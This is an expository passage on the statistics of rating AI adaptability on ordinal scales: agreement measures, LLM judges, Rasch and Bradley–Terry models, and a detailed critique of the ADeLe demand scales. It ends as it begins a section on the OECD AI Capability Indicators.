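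The disagreement is partly about which risks matter. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (Williams, 2021) describes four people who rate their satisfaction with life. The two who own pets are more satisfied than the two who don't. If their answers are coded 1, 2, 3 and 4, a standard test finds no significant difference between the pairs (p = 0.106). If they are coded 0, 1, 1000 and 1002, which keeps the order, the difference is highly significant (p < 0.001). Williams accepts that a researcher who would never use the second coding may not care. However, valuing level 4 at 3.5 isn't absurd in that way, and it was enough to reverse the ranking of A and B.

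Another common defence is that adding up answers to many questions produces a scale with equal steps. Williams replies that this may bring the totals closer to a bell curve but gives no way to check that the steps are equal. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) reports that researchers still dispute how to treat such totals but largely agree that they should not treat a single rating as an evenly spaced number. This applies to expert verdicts on a system's adaptability, which are usually single ratings.

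*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) provides the strongest evidence against averaging. In three leading psychology journals, every article that analysed ordinal data had treated the levels as evenly spaced. The paper shows that this can make groups seem to differ when they don't, hide real differences and even reverse the order of two groups. Averaging several ratings did not solve the problem.

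Their argument uses a model in which each rater has an impression that can take any value, and a rating records only the interval into which it falls. If impressions of a system follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the chance of a rating of k is

P(k) = Φ((τ_k − μ) / σ) − Φ((τ_(k−1) − μ) / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the thresholds τ mark the boundaries between levels. Suppose the thresholds are evenly spaced, at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5:

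| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Average impression (μ) | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Spread of impressions (σ) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Average rating | 4.19 | 3.97 |

Raters have a higher opinion of D on average, but D gets the lower average rating. This is because they disagree more about D, and the scale records an impression of 7 as a 5 while leaving an impression of 2 unchanged. The reversal happens even though the thresholds are evenly spaced.

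Norman may well be right about typical studies, since the example needs a large difference in spread and an average close to the top of the scale. But ratings of AI could easily meet both conditions, because experts probably disagree more about a strange new system than about a familiar one, and the systems that attract most interest are near the top. An average is a reasonable guide when two systems differ by a level or more, but not when they differ by 0.2.

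### Changes within a level and above the top

A rating on a five-level scale carries at most log₂(5), or about 2.3 bits, of information, and a rating on a six-level scale carries at most about 2.6 bits. Ratings reach this maximum only when all levels are equally common. If 70% of systems are at level 3, 20% at level 4, and 5% each at levels 2 and 5, a rating carries only about 1.3 bits.

Grouping the ARC-AGI-3 scores from the standard harness into five levels of 20 percentage points each would lose information. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% in March, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% in July, would both be at level 1, although Sol scored more than 15 times as much. GPT-6 Astra (62.7%) and GPT-6.2 Astra (70.3%) would both be at level 4, but a rise from 79% to 81% would move a system up a level.

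Every system that exceeds the requirements for the highest level gets the same rating, so the scale also has a ceiling effect. If level 5 means "learns a new game as efficiently as a person", a system that just manages this gets a 5, and so does GPT-6 Astra with its provider's adapter, which needed about half as many moves per game level as the human baseline. A system can also decline from far above the requirement to just above it without losing its 5. Adding a level 6 helps distinguish new systems, but earlier ratings are comparable with the new ones only if someone repeats them.

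Averaging the scores of several raters can recover some of the lost detail. The average of ten ratings on a five-level scale can take 41 values, and a system just below level 4 will usually get more 4s than one just above the bottom of level 3. This works only if the raters' impressions vary, because if all ten apply the same boundary in the same way, both systems get ten 3s.

### How many levels raters can use

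More levels don't help if raters cannot tell them apart. *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (Preston and Colman, 2000) reports an experiment in which 149 people, mostly students, rated a shop or restaurant on scales with between 2 and 101 levels. Most of them did so again one to three weeks later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.86 for three levels, 0.91 for five and 0.92 for six. It peaked at 0.94 for eight and nine levels, then fell to 0.90 for 101. The difference between five levels and the best scales was not statistically significant.

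*How continuous is continuous enough?* (2026), by Yang, Sung and Chou, found a larger loss from using few levels. They had 3,434 Taiwanese pupils rate their interest in various kinds of work. Averaged over six types of interest, reliability was 0.72 with five levels, 0.80 with seven, 0.83 with nine and 0.88 when pupils marked a point on a continuous line. The gains slowed sharply after seven or eight levels. In their simulations, asking more questions improved reliability more than adding levels did. With 11 questions and five levels, reliability was 0.84. Increasing the number of questions to 21 raised it to 0.92, while replacing the five levels with a continuous line raised it only to 0.86. This suggests that a tester with limited time would do better to ask for separate ratings of several aspects of adaptability than for one overall rating on a ten-level scale.

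These people were rating shops or their own interests, which they knew well. Experts who rate an AI system from published results have less to go on, so they may not be able to use even five levels consistently. *Rasch analysis of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire* reports that the lower and middle levels of a seven-level scale appeared redundant, because people could not reliably distinguish them. People also have stable habits in how they use a scale, such as avoiding its ends, and these can raise reliability without adding any information about the thing being rated. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* cites an estimate that such habits account for up to 25% of the variation in scores.

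Language models have a similar problem when they act as judges. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes an earlier test in which GPT-4 graded answers from 1 to 10. When compared with human grades, its scores separated only three groups of answers, roughly 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six language models grade the same 150 items on three scales. The students and models agreed most on the scale from 0 to 5, less on 0 to 100 and least on 0 to 10. This mildly supports short scales, but the raters could give fractions such as 3.7, so the experiment compared the range of the numbers and not the number of levels.

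### Measuring agreement

A simple way to check raters is to count how often they choose the same level. But if nearly all systems get a 3, raters will often agree by chance. For two raters, weighted kappa corrects for this:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij · O_ij) / (Σ w_ij · E_ij)

O_ij is the share of systems that one rater puts at level i and the other at level j. E_ij is the share we would expect if the raters chose independently but each used every level as often as they actually did. The weight w_ij is the penalty for a disagreement. It is often (i − j)², which makes the penalty for a two-level gap four times that for a one-level gap and again assumes that the steps between levels are equal. Ordinary kappa gives every disagreement the same penalty. In both versions, perfect agreement scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0.

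Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

In Krippendorff's alpha, D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same system, and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled among the systems. The ordinal version of alpha uses only the order of the levels.

A third measure, r_WG, describes agreement about a single system:

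r_WG = 1 − s² / ((A² − 1) / 12)

Here s² is the variance of the ratings and A is the number of levels. The expression (A² − 1)/12 is what the variance would be if raters were equally likely to pick each level, which is 2 for five levels. The ratings 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4 have a variance of 1.2, so r_WG is 0.4.

These measures can give very different impressions of the same ratings. Suppose two raters judge ten systems on five levels. Each gives nine systems a 3 and one system a 4, but they choose different systems for the 4:

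| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Identical ratings | 80% |
| Kappa, weighted or not | −0.11 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.06 |
| r_WG, averaged over the systems | 0.95 |

Kappa is negative because two raters with these habits would agree on 82% of systems by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), slightly more than the 80% they did agree on. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that they can tell the systems apart. A negative kappa does not mean they are bad raters, though, because if all ten systems belong at level 3, each rater made only one mistake.

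When ratings cluster, even modest disagreement lowers alpha a good deal. *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education*, a 2026 paper on a benchmark for language teaching, notes this effect in its pilot ratings, most of which were 4s and 5s. When the rated items vary widely, disagreement has less effect on measured reliability. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that their panels of models were highly reliable over all six benchmarks together, but that the models agreed much less on open-ended tasks such as judging summaries.

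The r_WG of 0.95 is also misleading because it compares the raters with someone who uses all five levels equally often, which few people do. Raters who avoided the extremes and picked at random among 2, 3 and 4 would average an r_WG of about 0.67.

None of these measures can detect an error that all the raters make. If everyone mistakes memorised answers for learning, agreement will be excellent.

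### Why adaptability is hard to rate

Several weaknesses of ratings are especially serious when rating adaptability. One is the halo effect, in which a strong impression of one quality raises the ratings of others. A system that explains itself fluently may seem adaptable even if it repeats a failed command, as some of the models in the terminal experiment did. A rater who sees only the final report may never learn about the repeated commands.

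Raters' reference points also shift. In December 2024, o3's score on ARC-AGI-1 was a breakthrough, and an expert might have rated its adaptability 4 out of 5. Two years later the same expert, used to systems that learn whole games without instructions, might give the same performance a 2. A 2024 system and a 2026 system that are both rated 4 therefore need not be equally adaptable, and a flat series of yearly ratings could conceal rapid progress.

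Level descriptions often combine several traits. Level 4, for example, might read "notices unexpected changes, revises its plan without help and applies what it has learned to other tasks". A system may have some of these abilities and lack others. In the Polycraft tests, one agent often failed to cope with the kind of change it detected most reliably. A rater has to decide whether noticing without recovering deserves a 4, a 3 or a 2, and raters will disagree. Three traits that a system either has or lacks make eight possible profiles, more than a five-level scale can distinguish.

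To rate adaptability, a person must also know what was new to the system. For commercial models, the people who know this mostly work for the developer and have an interest in a high rating. Outside experts have to guess, and two of them can give the same rating because they made the same guess.

Raters must also agree on which system they are rating. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on its harness, so two raters could reasonably give Astra different levels if they had different harnesses in mind.

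### Better rubrics and more raters

A good rubric can separate the traits, describe observable behaviour and attach an example to each level. For adaptability, it might record how many attempts the system needed after a change and whether it had help. Fixed examples also slow the drift in reference points. But they become less useful over time, because once developers have trained a system on the situation that illustrates level 5, the system can pass it without adapting.

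In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model follows such rubrics. They described seven levels, from −3 to +3, for each of 28 tendencies, such as risk aversion. They had GPT-4o write 8,376 multiple-choice items, each with an option intended to be the right answer over a particular range of levels. They then gave GPT-5.1 the rubric and the item and asked it to identify that range. It matched both ends exactly on 30.5% of items and came within one level at both ends on 83.2%.

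The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because only six ranges were used, each equally often. A rater who ignored the items and always answered "−2 to +2" would be within one level at both ends on 67% of them. It is also unclear which model was at fault when they differed, because GPT-4o may have written items that did not fit their intended range.

More raters reduce the errors that vary from person to person. If all raters share an error of b levels and their individual errors have a standard deviation of s, the average of n ratings has a typical error of

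√(b² + s²/n)

With a shared error of b = 0.5 levels and an individual error of s = 0.8, the typical error is 0.64 levels for four raters and 0.51 for a hundred. The extra 96 raters remove nearly all the individual error but none of the shared error. Adding raters therefore cannot correct a halo effect that influences everyone or a reference point that has moved for the whole field. It also cannot supply missing knowledge of the training data unless one of the raters has it. Unequal steps, bundled traits and a low top level are faults in the scale, so they remain however many people use it.

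### Comparisons and statistical models

Instead of assigning levels, raters can say which of two systems is more adaptable. The Bradley–Terry model turns such comparisons into scores θ:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

If system A scores 1 higher than system B, raters prefer A 73% of the time, wherever the two systems are on the scale. The scale therefore has a defined unit and no top level, and raters don't need to agree on what "level 4" means. But comparisons give only relative positions. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rater who prefers A to B cannot record that both are bad. Comparisons also don't reduce the halo effect.

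Katoch and colleagues add terms for known biases to the model and apply it to MT-Bench, a conversation test with GPT-4 as the judge. They estimate that GPT-4 favours models from its own developer by 0.411 units, enough for those models to win about 60% of comparisons between equally good answers. They also report that GPT-4 favours whichever answer comes second, although the printed confidence interval for that effect includes zero.

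About one pair of models in ten changed order after the correction. Models from the judge's own family moved up, although removing favouritism should lower them. The result shows that a ranking can depend on how analysts treat bias, but it is poor evidence for the corrected ranking. Katoch and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet checked on a large scale whether such corrected scores track the ability they are meant to measure.

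For ratings in levels, ordinal regression uses the model of impressions and thresholds described earlier, and estimates the thresholds from the data instead of assuming equal steps. The many-facet Rasch model, one of a family known as item response models, also allows for strict raters and hard tasks:

P(level k) ∝ exp( Σ (θ − δ − α − τ_m) ), with the sum running over m = 1 to k

Here θ is the system's ability, δ the difficulty of the task, α the strictness of the rater and τ_m the threshold for level m.

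Suppose Ana gives system A a 4 and Ben gives system B a 3. Both also rated system C, which got a 4 from Ana and a 2 from Ben, so Ben is evidently stricter. Ben placed B above C, while Ana placed A level with C, so B is probably more adaptable than A despite its lower score. The model makes this kind of adjustment for all raters and systems at once, which is possible only if the raters have some systems in common.

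Ordinal models are still uncommon, although software for them is free and Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) wrote a tutorial on it for psychologists. Syiem and Velloso examined 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human–computer interaction and found about 590 analyses of ordinal data. Ten of those analyses used cumulative ordinal regression, which Syiem and Velloso recommend.

The distances these models estimate between levels depend on the assumption that impressions follow a particular curve. Estimating the thresholds also takes a lot of ratings, and five experts per system may be too few. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes a version for small samples, in which one rating of 5 also raises the estimated chance of a 4. Its simplest calculation fixes the thresholds in advance, so the analyst again has to assume how far apart the levels are. Most such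 models also place each system on a single line, so if noticing a change and recovering from it are separate abilities, a better estimate of the thresholds will not distinguish them.

### Whether a level means the same for people and AI

Many rating scales for abilities come from research on people. Before using one to compare people with AI, a researcher needs evidence of measurement invariance, which means that a person and an AI system with the same adaptability have the same chance of each rating:

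P(rating | adaptability, person) = P(rating | adaptability, AI)

A scale for people can rely on abilities that usually occur together. Someone who solves differential equations can also compare decimals, so a rater who has seen them solve one need not check whether they can compare decimals. Stanford HAI gives the example of AI that solves differential equations but may answer that 2.11 is greater than 2.9. If level 4 assumes everything in levels 1 to 3, an AI system can meet the description of level 4 but fail at level 2, and no single level describes it correctly.

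Some results from performance tests support the same conclusion. For example, misleading variable names in short programs caused the best models much more difficulty than they caused students. A scale that ranked surprises by how difficult people find them would rank this one too low for those models.

Olawale Salaudeen, one of the organisers of the Stanford HAI workshop on AI measurement, says researchers too often attribute human traits to AI without a scientific basis. The workshop discussed the jingle fallacy, psychologists' term for assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. "Adaptability" is probably an example, since it may refer to a person staying calm and learning from a setback, or to a language model having seen so many situations in training that few are new. Romero and colleagues face the same question with the need to achieve and the belief that achievement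 is important, which psychologists treat as separate tendencies. They give AI a separate rubric for each, but say nobody has yet shown that the distinction holds for artificial agents.

Researchers could test invariance by giving people and AI systems the same set of changed tasks and comparing how the changes rank in difficulty for each group. If the rankings are similar, a common scale is at least plausible. They could then give people and systems with the same rating a change that neither group has met, and compare their recovery curves. If people at level 3 recover within five attempts and AI systems at level 3 never do, level 3 means something different for each group, even if the raters agreed closely.

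## Rating tasks from 0 to 5: the ADeLe scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). Raters judge how much of each ability a task demands, instead of rating an AI system's adaptability directly. The method then estimates a system's ability from which tasks the system gets right. *Nature* published a later version under the same title (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026).

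Rating tasks instead of systems avoids some of the usual problems with ratings. The raters never see the system, so its fluent explanations cannot influence their ratings, and they need to rate each task only once, however many systems attempt it. But they have to judge what makes a task hard, including how unfamiliar it is.

### Eighteen scales

Each of the 18 scales has a rubric that describes six levels, from 0 to 5+, with three example tasks per level. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, understanding other minds, and learning and abstraction, and five cover fields of knowledge.

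The other two, volume and atypicality, cover features that make a task harder without requiring more skill or knowledge. Volume is the time a competent person would need. Ten easy sums marked as a single question are harder than one sum, because someone who gets each sum right 98% of the time gets all ten right only 82% of the time. Unguessability, scored separately from 0 to 100, is the percentage chance that a guess is wrong, so a question with four options scores 75.

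The levels are meant to show how rare the required ability is among people. A task's level is the smallest number l for which a random group of 10^l people has at least a 95% chance of including someone who can do it. (Zhou and colleagues write "highest", but a larger group can only raise the chance, so they must mean the smallest.) At level 3, between about 0.3% and 3% of people can do the task, and both percentages are ten times smaller at each higher level.

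This is only a rule of thumb, and the examples don't always fit it. The rubrics for academic knowledge use stages of education, from elementary school at level 1 to graduate school at level 5+. One example of level 3 in the formal sciences is basic geometric shapes and their properties, which surely more than 3% of people know. These rubrics don't include the rule about groups of people, so a rater has to rely on the stages and examples.

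Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. They gave GPT-4o one question and one rubric at a time and asked it to reason step by step before choosing a whole number from 0 to 5. This produced 289,944 ratings.

### From success rates to an ability level

To find a model's ability on one scale, the researchers sort the questions by their demand level on that scale. They leave out any question that has a higher level on another scale, so that a failure caused by a lack of medical knowledge doesn't count against the model's logic. Then they calculate the success rate at each level and fit a falling curve:

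P(success at level d) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here k is the steepness of the curve, and a is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. This made-up example shows one model's success rates, and two tests of 100 questions each:

| Demand level | Success rate (%) | Questions in an easy test | Questions in a hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | 88 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 73 | 10 | 10 |
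| 4 | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 27 | 10 | 50 |

The model would score 80% on the easy test and 49% on the hard one. Its ability level is 4.0 on both, because the mix of questions doesn't change its success rate at each difficulty level, and a curve with a = 4 and k = 1 fits those rates. An ability level of 4 means the model gets about half of the level-4 questions right.

In the study, Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of 3,785 questions correctly on the natural science scale, which gave it an ability level of 4.3. Zhou and colleagues point out that they could have lowered its accuracy below 40% by repeating the hardest questions many times, without changing its ability level.

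The reported ability is the area under the curve, which is almost the same as *a* if the curve starts near 100%. In the example, the area is 4.02. The two can differ a lot for a weak model with a flat curve. If *a* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, the area is 1.95, so the model would get an "ability" of nearly 2 even though its success rate has already fallen to 50% at level 1.

The study tested 15 models. Larger models did better mainly on the knowledge scales. Models trained to reason before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, did better on logic, mathematics, identifying relevant information and understanding other minds. Only about 300 questions tested understanding other minds, however. Nearly all the questions are self-contained, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few involve interaction or adaptive decisions. The ability levels therefore provide almost no evidence of whether a model can recover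 after something changes.

### Unfamiliar and difficult questions

Atypicality is the scale most relevant to generalisation, because it rates how unlikely a question is to have appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in tests:

| Level | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The identical question appears many times, and its answer is widely known | Naming the capital of France |
| 1 | The task is very common, and this question probably appears often | The derivative of sin(x) |
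| 2 | The task is moderately common, but this question may appear only in other versions | A mathematics olympiad problem |
| 3 | The task is fairly common, but this question is rare | Adding a 16-digit number to a 17-digit one |
| 4 | The question is infrequent, or its presentation is unusual | Working out which of five people are liars from their statements about each other |
| 5+ | The task is unlike those in the usual sources, or the question has no close relatives there | Designing 20 Formula 1 circuits in the shapes of constellations |

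ADeLe rates unfamiliarity separately from difficulty. The olympiad problem is much harder than the long addition but gets a lower atypicality level. Two of the study's own questions, one about Baron Todd and one about a 58-year-old man, both got a 3 for atypicality. The question about the man, which comes from a set of medical calculations, also got a 5 for knowledge of applied science, while the one about Baron Todd got a 0. If a model does badly on questions like the medical one but well on questions like the Baron Todd one, unfamiliarity is probably not the reason.

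In the full set of questions, however, atypicality ratings correlate strongly with most of the other demands, so unfamiliar questions are usually also difficult. The rule for leaving out questions adds to the problem, because the level-1 group for atypicality contains only questions at level 1 or below on everything else, while the level-4 group can include questions at level 4 for logic and knowledge. A model's success rate would therefore be lower at level 4 than at level 1 even if unfamiliarity had no effect. A fairer comparison would vary only atypicality and keep the other demands the same, which is roughly what researchers attempt when they alter familiar questions.

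The top of the scale also has no questions. Under the rubric, any task found in standard tests or benchmarks should score below 5. All 16,108 questions come from benchmarks, so if GPT-4o followed the rubric, none of them is at level 5+. That level is for the most unfamiliar tasks, which matter most for testing adaptability.

### Rating familiarity without the training data

GPT-4o rates atypicality from the question and the rubric alone. It has no access to any model's training data, so at best it estimates how common a question is in public text. It can probably do this well for very common or very rare questions, such as one about the capital of France or one about constellation-shaped racing circuits.

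The middle levels are much harder to judge. Olympiad problems are usually published with their solutions, so a model may have memorised one that counts under the rubric as unlikely to appear in exactly the same form. Conversely, the two numbers in the long addition have probably never appeared together before, but the task may not be new to a model trained on millions of sums. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) summarises a study by Spiesberger and colleagues which found that contamination is widespread, and that training on the same type of task can be almost the same as training on copies of the test. A rater who has never seen the training data cannot detect this.

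Each question also gets a single atypicality rating for all models, although their training data differ. The right rating for a puzzle about liars might be 4 for a model from 2022 and 1 for a model whose developer generated thousands of such puzzles for training. The ratings will go out of date as later models train on the public questions.

Researchers could test the ratings with a model whose training data is public, by searching that data for each question and its close variants and checking whether the number of matches falls steadily from level 0 to level 4. Until someone does this, it is safer to treat the ratings as informed guesses about public text than as measurements of what a model has seen.

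### Agreement with people

Five of the study's authors also rated a sample of 50 questions for each scale, with at least three questions from every level. Three of the five rated each question. Their agreement, measured by r_WG, averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.70 for knowledge of social science to 0.91 for three other scales. If their ratings of a question differed by two levels or more, they discussed it until they agreed. Otherwise they used the majority rating.

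The agreement between this consensus and GPT-4o ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 and averaged 0.86. These figures are almost certainly r_WG values, as Zhou and colleagues report in their methods section. Their results section calls the same figures Spearman correlations, which would show how similarly the people and GPT-4o ranked the questions.

An r_WG of 0.86 is less impressive than a correlation of 0.86 would be. On a six-level scale, two identical ratings score 1, ratings one level apart score 0.83, and ratings two levels apart score 0.31. GPT-4o would therefore average about 0.86 if it missed the consensus by one level on four questions out of five, or if it matched the consensus on four out of five and missed by two levels on the rest. Its r_WG for atypicality was 0.83, which is what it would get if it were one level off every time.

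Researchers often treat 0.7 as the threshold for good agreement, but two raters who picked at random among three neighbouring levels would average 0.77. The published figures therefore show that GPT-4o's ratings are usually close to the consensus, but they don't show that it can tell a 2 from a 3.

The human raters sometimes misread a term, lacked the expertise for a question or could not explain their ratings afterwards, perhaps because they were tired. Zhou and colleagues therefore don't treat human ratings as the gold standard. They argue that a rubric should also be judged by how well it predicts which questions models get right.

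### Other evidence on language models as raters

The study contains a second, less noticed test of GPT-4o as a rater. Before the demand ratings, Zhou and colleagues had it rate each question from 1 to 5 on three aspects of quality, and they removed every question that got a 1 for any of them. A computer scientist checked 50 of the 1s for each aspect:

| What GPT-4o rated | Checker agreed (%) | Checker disagreed (%) | Checker was uncertain (%) |
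|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the official answer | 32 | 6 | 62 |
| Objectivity of the question | 68 | 10 | 22 |
| Clarity of the question | 70 | 22 | 8 |

GPT-4o was right more often than wrong, but about a fifth of the questions it rated as unclear seemed fine to the checker. The checker usually could not judge the accuracy of answers, so the reliability of GPT-4o's accuracy ratings is unknown.

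Language models did much better when they had an answer key. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the tested models' answers from 1 to 5, where 5 meant surely correct. The researchers checked 100 grades by hand and found that 98 were right. They had already removed the roughly 12% of questions on which the two graders disagreed about GPT-4o's own answers, so the remaining questions were probably easier to grade.

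Newer raters can also have trouble assigning the exact level, as GPT-5.1 did with the seven-level rubrics of Romero and colleagues. AI Evaluation Digest, whose contributors include several of ADeLe's developers, reports growing evidence that benchmark scores can appear to plateau because the judge makes errors rather than because the systems have reached a limit.

Random errors in GPT-4o's ratings place some questions in groups for the wrong level, which tends to flatten the curve. If GPT-4o consistently rates questions on one scale a level too high, every model's measured ability on that scale rises by about a level. This wouldn't change the models' ranking, but their ability levels would be wrong.

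### Predicting success on new tasks and benchmarks

The demand ratings can also help predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined) to estimate the model's probability of success from a question's 18 demand levels and its unguessability.

They compared this predictor with two others that used the text of the question. One was a random forest whose input was the average of numerical codes for the words. The other was Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, with extra training for this purpose.

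The table gives each predictor's AUROC and calibration error. AUROC is the chance that the predictor assigns a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, so lower is better. Both are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

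| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word codes | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.840 / 0.043 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.788 / 0.075 |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 / 0.037 | 0.480 / 0.114 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

Zhou and colleagues describe the second and third rows as out of distribution because the predictor had not trained on those tasks or benchmarks. The language model being tested may still have seen the questions many times. The experiment shows that demand ratings help people anticipate a model's results on a new benchmark, but it doesn't measure how well the model itself generalises.

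On new benchmarks, the demand ratings had a smaller advantage for reasoning models. They beat the trained Llama by 0.045 to 0.106 for the nine models that don't reason at length before answering, but by only 0.006 to 0.044 for the six that do. For o1, the most accurate model in the study, the ratings scored 0.710 and Llama scored 0.704, though the ratings were much better calibrated, with an error of 0.015 against Llama's 0.095. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker prediction partly to a shortage of questions hard enough for the strongest models. If they are right, the battery needs harder questions before it can predict today's models well.

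The baselines may also have been too easy to beat. The demand ratings come from GPT-4o, a far more capable model than the 8-billion-parameter Llama, so some of the advantage could come from using a stronger model to read the questions rather than from the scales. GPT-4o was also the most predictable of the 15 models, with an AUROC of 0.882 on familiar tasks. The two predictors that used no ratings also did best on GPT-4o, so its predictability probably has a cause other than GPT-4o rating the questions by its own standards. One possible cause is the removal of questions on which its answers were hard to grade.

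Not all 19 numbers matter equally. In the 2026 supplement, Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with different selections:

| Information given to the predictor | Same tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 numbers | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| The six most useful | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

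They take the last row as evidence that contamination, long questions and guessable answers explain a large part of models' success. The evidence for contamination is the weakest of the three. Atypicality, the measure that bears on it, was only the tenth most useful of the 19 numbers, while unguessability was the second. Atypicality is also not among the six that predict results on new benchmarks almost as well as the full set. This could mean that familiarity makes little difference to these models, that GPT-4o rates it inaccurately, or that the other ratings already reflect it.

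### Combining abilities and demands

A system's ability profile should also explain its individual failures. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the system will fail because its ability on the second scale is two levels below the task's demand.

This idea is hard to turn into a formula. The supplement tries one that needs no training. It converts the gap between ability a and demand d on each scale into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(d − a)), and averages the results. In the example, the four probabilities are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Their ordinary average is 67%, and their geometric mean, which gives more weight to low values, is 52%. Both rate success as more likely than failure, despite the 12% on one scale. With 18 scales, a single weakness would lower the average even less.

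The best version of this formula reached an average AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.839 for the random forest on familiar tasks. The same formula reached only 0.700 and 0.671 with two rival sets of categories, one of which was Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of educational goals.

Some failures have little to do with ability. Romero and colleagues describe an experiment that added measures of a model's tendencies to the 18 demand levels. Including how inclined the model was to answer without the necessary information improved predictions on tests in which half the questions had no answer in the accompanying text. A model that reads well but always offers an answer will fail the unanswerable questions for a reason that its ability profile doesn't show.

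*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025), an independent study, used 16 of the scales to choose small, varied samples of questions from large tests. With 0.25% of the questions in a collection of six benchmarks, it could predict a model's full score with an average error of 3.2%. This supports the idea that the ratings capture real differences between questions, but it offers no support for the atypicality scale, because the 16 scales cover only skills and knowledge.

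### Are the scales absolute?

Zhou and colleagues claim that their scales are absolute and that progress in AI will not saturate them. They are right in one important respect, because a system's ADeLe ability depends only on its own answers and the ratings of the questions. Many statistical methods instead estimate abilities by comparing systems with each other, so adding a new system can change the results for all of them. If researchers later add harder questions to ADeLe, an old model will mostly fail them and its ability level should hardly change.

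Zhou and colleagues make the stronger claim that these are ratio scales, like length, so level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. The raters assign ordered levels, and nobody measured the distances between them. The claim is based on the paper's rule about groups of people and on the common practice of treating five or more levels as evenly spaced.

The volume scale shows why this isn't enough, even though it is the easiest to check because it measures time. Level 1 runs from one second to one minute, a factor of 60, while levels 2, 3 and 4 each cover a factor of ten. A level-4 task therefore takes about 100 times as long as a level-2 task, not twice as long. The zero point is also a choice, and if it were one minute instead of one second, those two tasks would be at levels 3 and 1, and the first would seem three times as demanding as the second.

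The paper offers another interpretation, in which doubling the level halves the log odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Its own curves don't fit this interpretation. For the model in the worked example, the log odds fall from 3 at level 1 to 2 at level 2, a drop of a third rather than a half, and then to 0 at level 4.

Zhou and colleagues report that abilities rise less from the second-largest to the largest model in each of two families, and infer that making models bigger brings diminishing returns. But if the scale's steps are unequal, a small rise near the top could be a large improvement. The researchers acknowledge in the supplement that some experts consider such scales convenient rather than inherently meaningful, because any stretching of the scale that keeps the order would fit the data equally well.

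The top category poses a more practical problem because it combines level 5 questions with everything harder, and the battery has very few good questions in that range. Ability scores can still exceed 5 because the researchers extend the curve beyond the data. To make sure the curve falls, they add an artificial result of 0% at level 20 and give it half of the total weight.

Suppose a new model answers 99% of the questions correctly at every level. A curve that falls to 50% at level 8 would fit these results as well as one that falls to 50% at level 15. The method would still produce a number, so the scale would not look saturated, but these results would not be enough to tell this model from a much better one.

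Zhou and colleagues propose to solve this with a second rubric, which would divide the questions now rated 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+. That would help if raters can tell such hard questions apart, but people who lack the expertise to answer a question already had trouble rating it. The rule about groups of people would also approach its limit at level 10, where only about 2 to 25 people in the world could answer a question. It cannot rank questions that nobody can answer.

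Researchers have begun to check the lower levels against data from people. AI Evaluation Digest describes a 2026 preprint that uses language models to estimate, from the results of limited groups, what share of the world's population could answer each question. It finds that this share falls by a different factor per level on each of the 18 scales, which suggests that one step up does not always mean ten times fewer people could answer. If so, a 4 for logic and a 4 for social science are not equally demanding, and comparing them within a model's profile could mislead.

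## Experts rating AI on five levels: the OECD indicators

The OECD has experts judge AI itself, whereas ADeLe's raters judge tasks. It publishes one level from 1 to 5 for each of nine human abilities. It released these AI Capability Indicators as a beta version in June 2025, after five years of work, and invited comments. Thirty-two experts wrote the technical chapters behind the scales, and another 25 reviewed them. The indicators are intended for policy makers who have to plan education and employment but can't interpret benchmark results.

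Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and a system at level 5 can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The ratings describe the best systems of November 2024:

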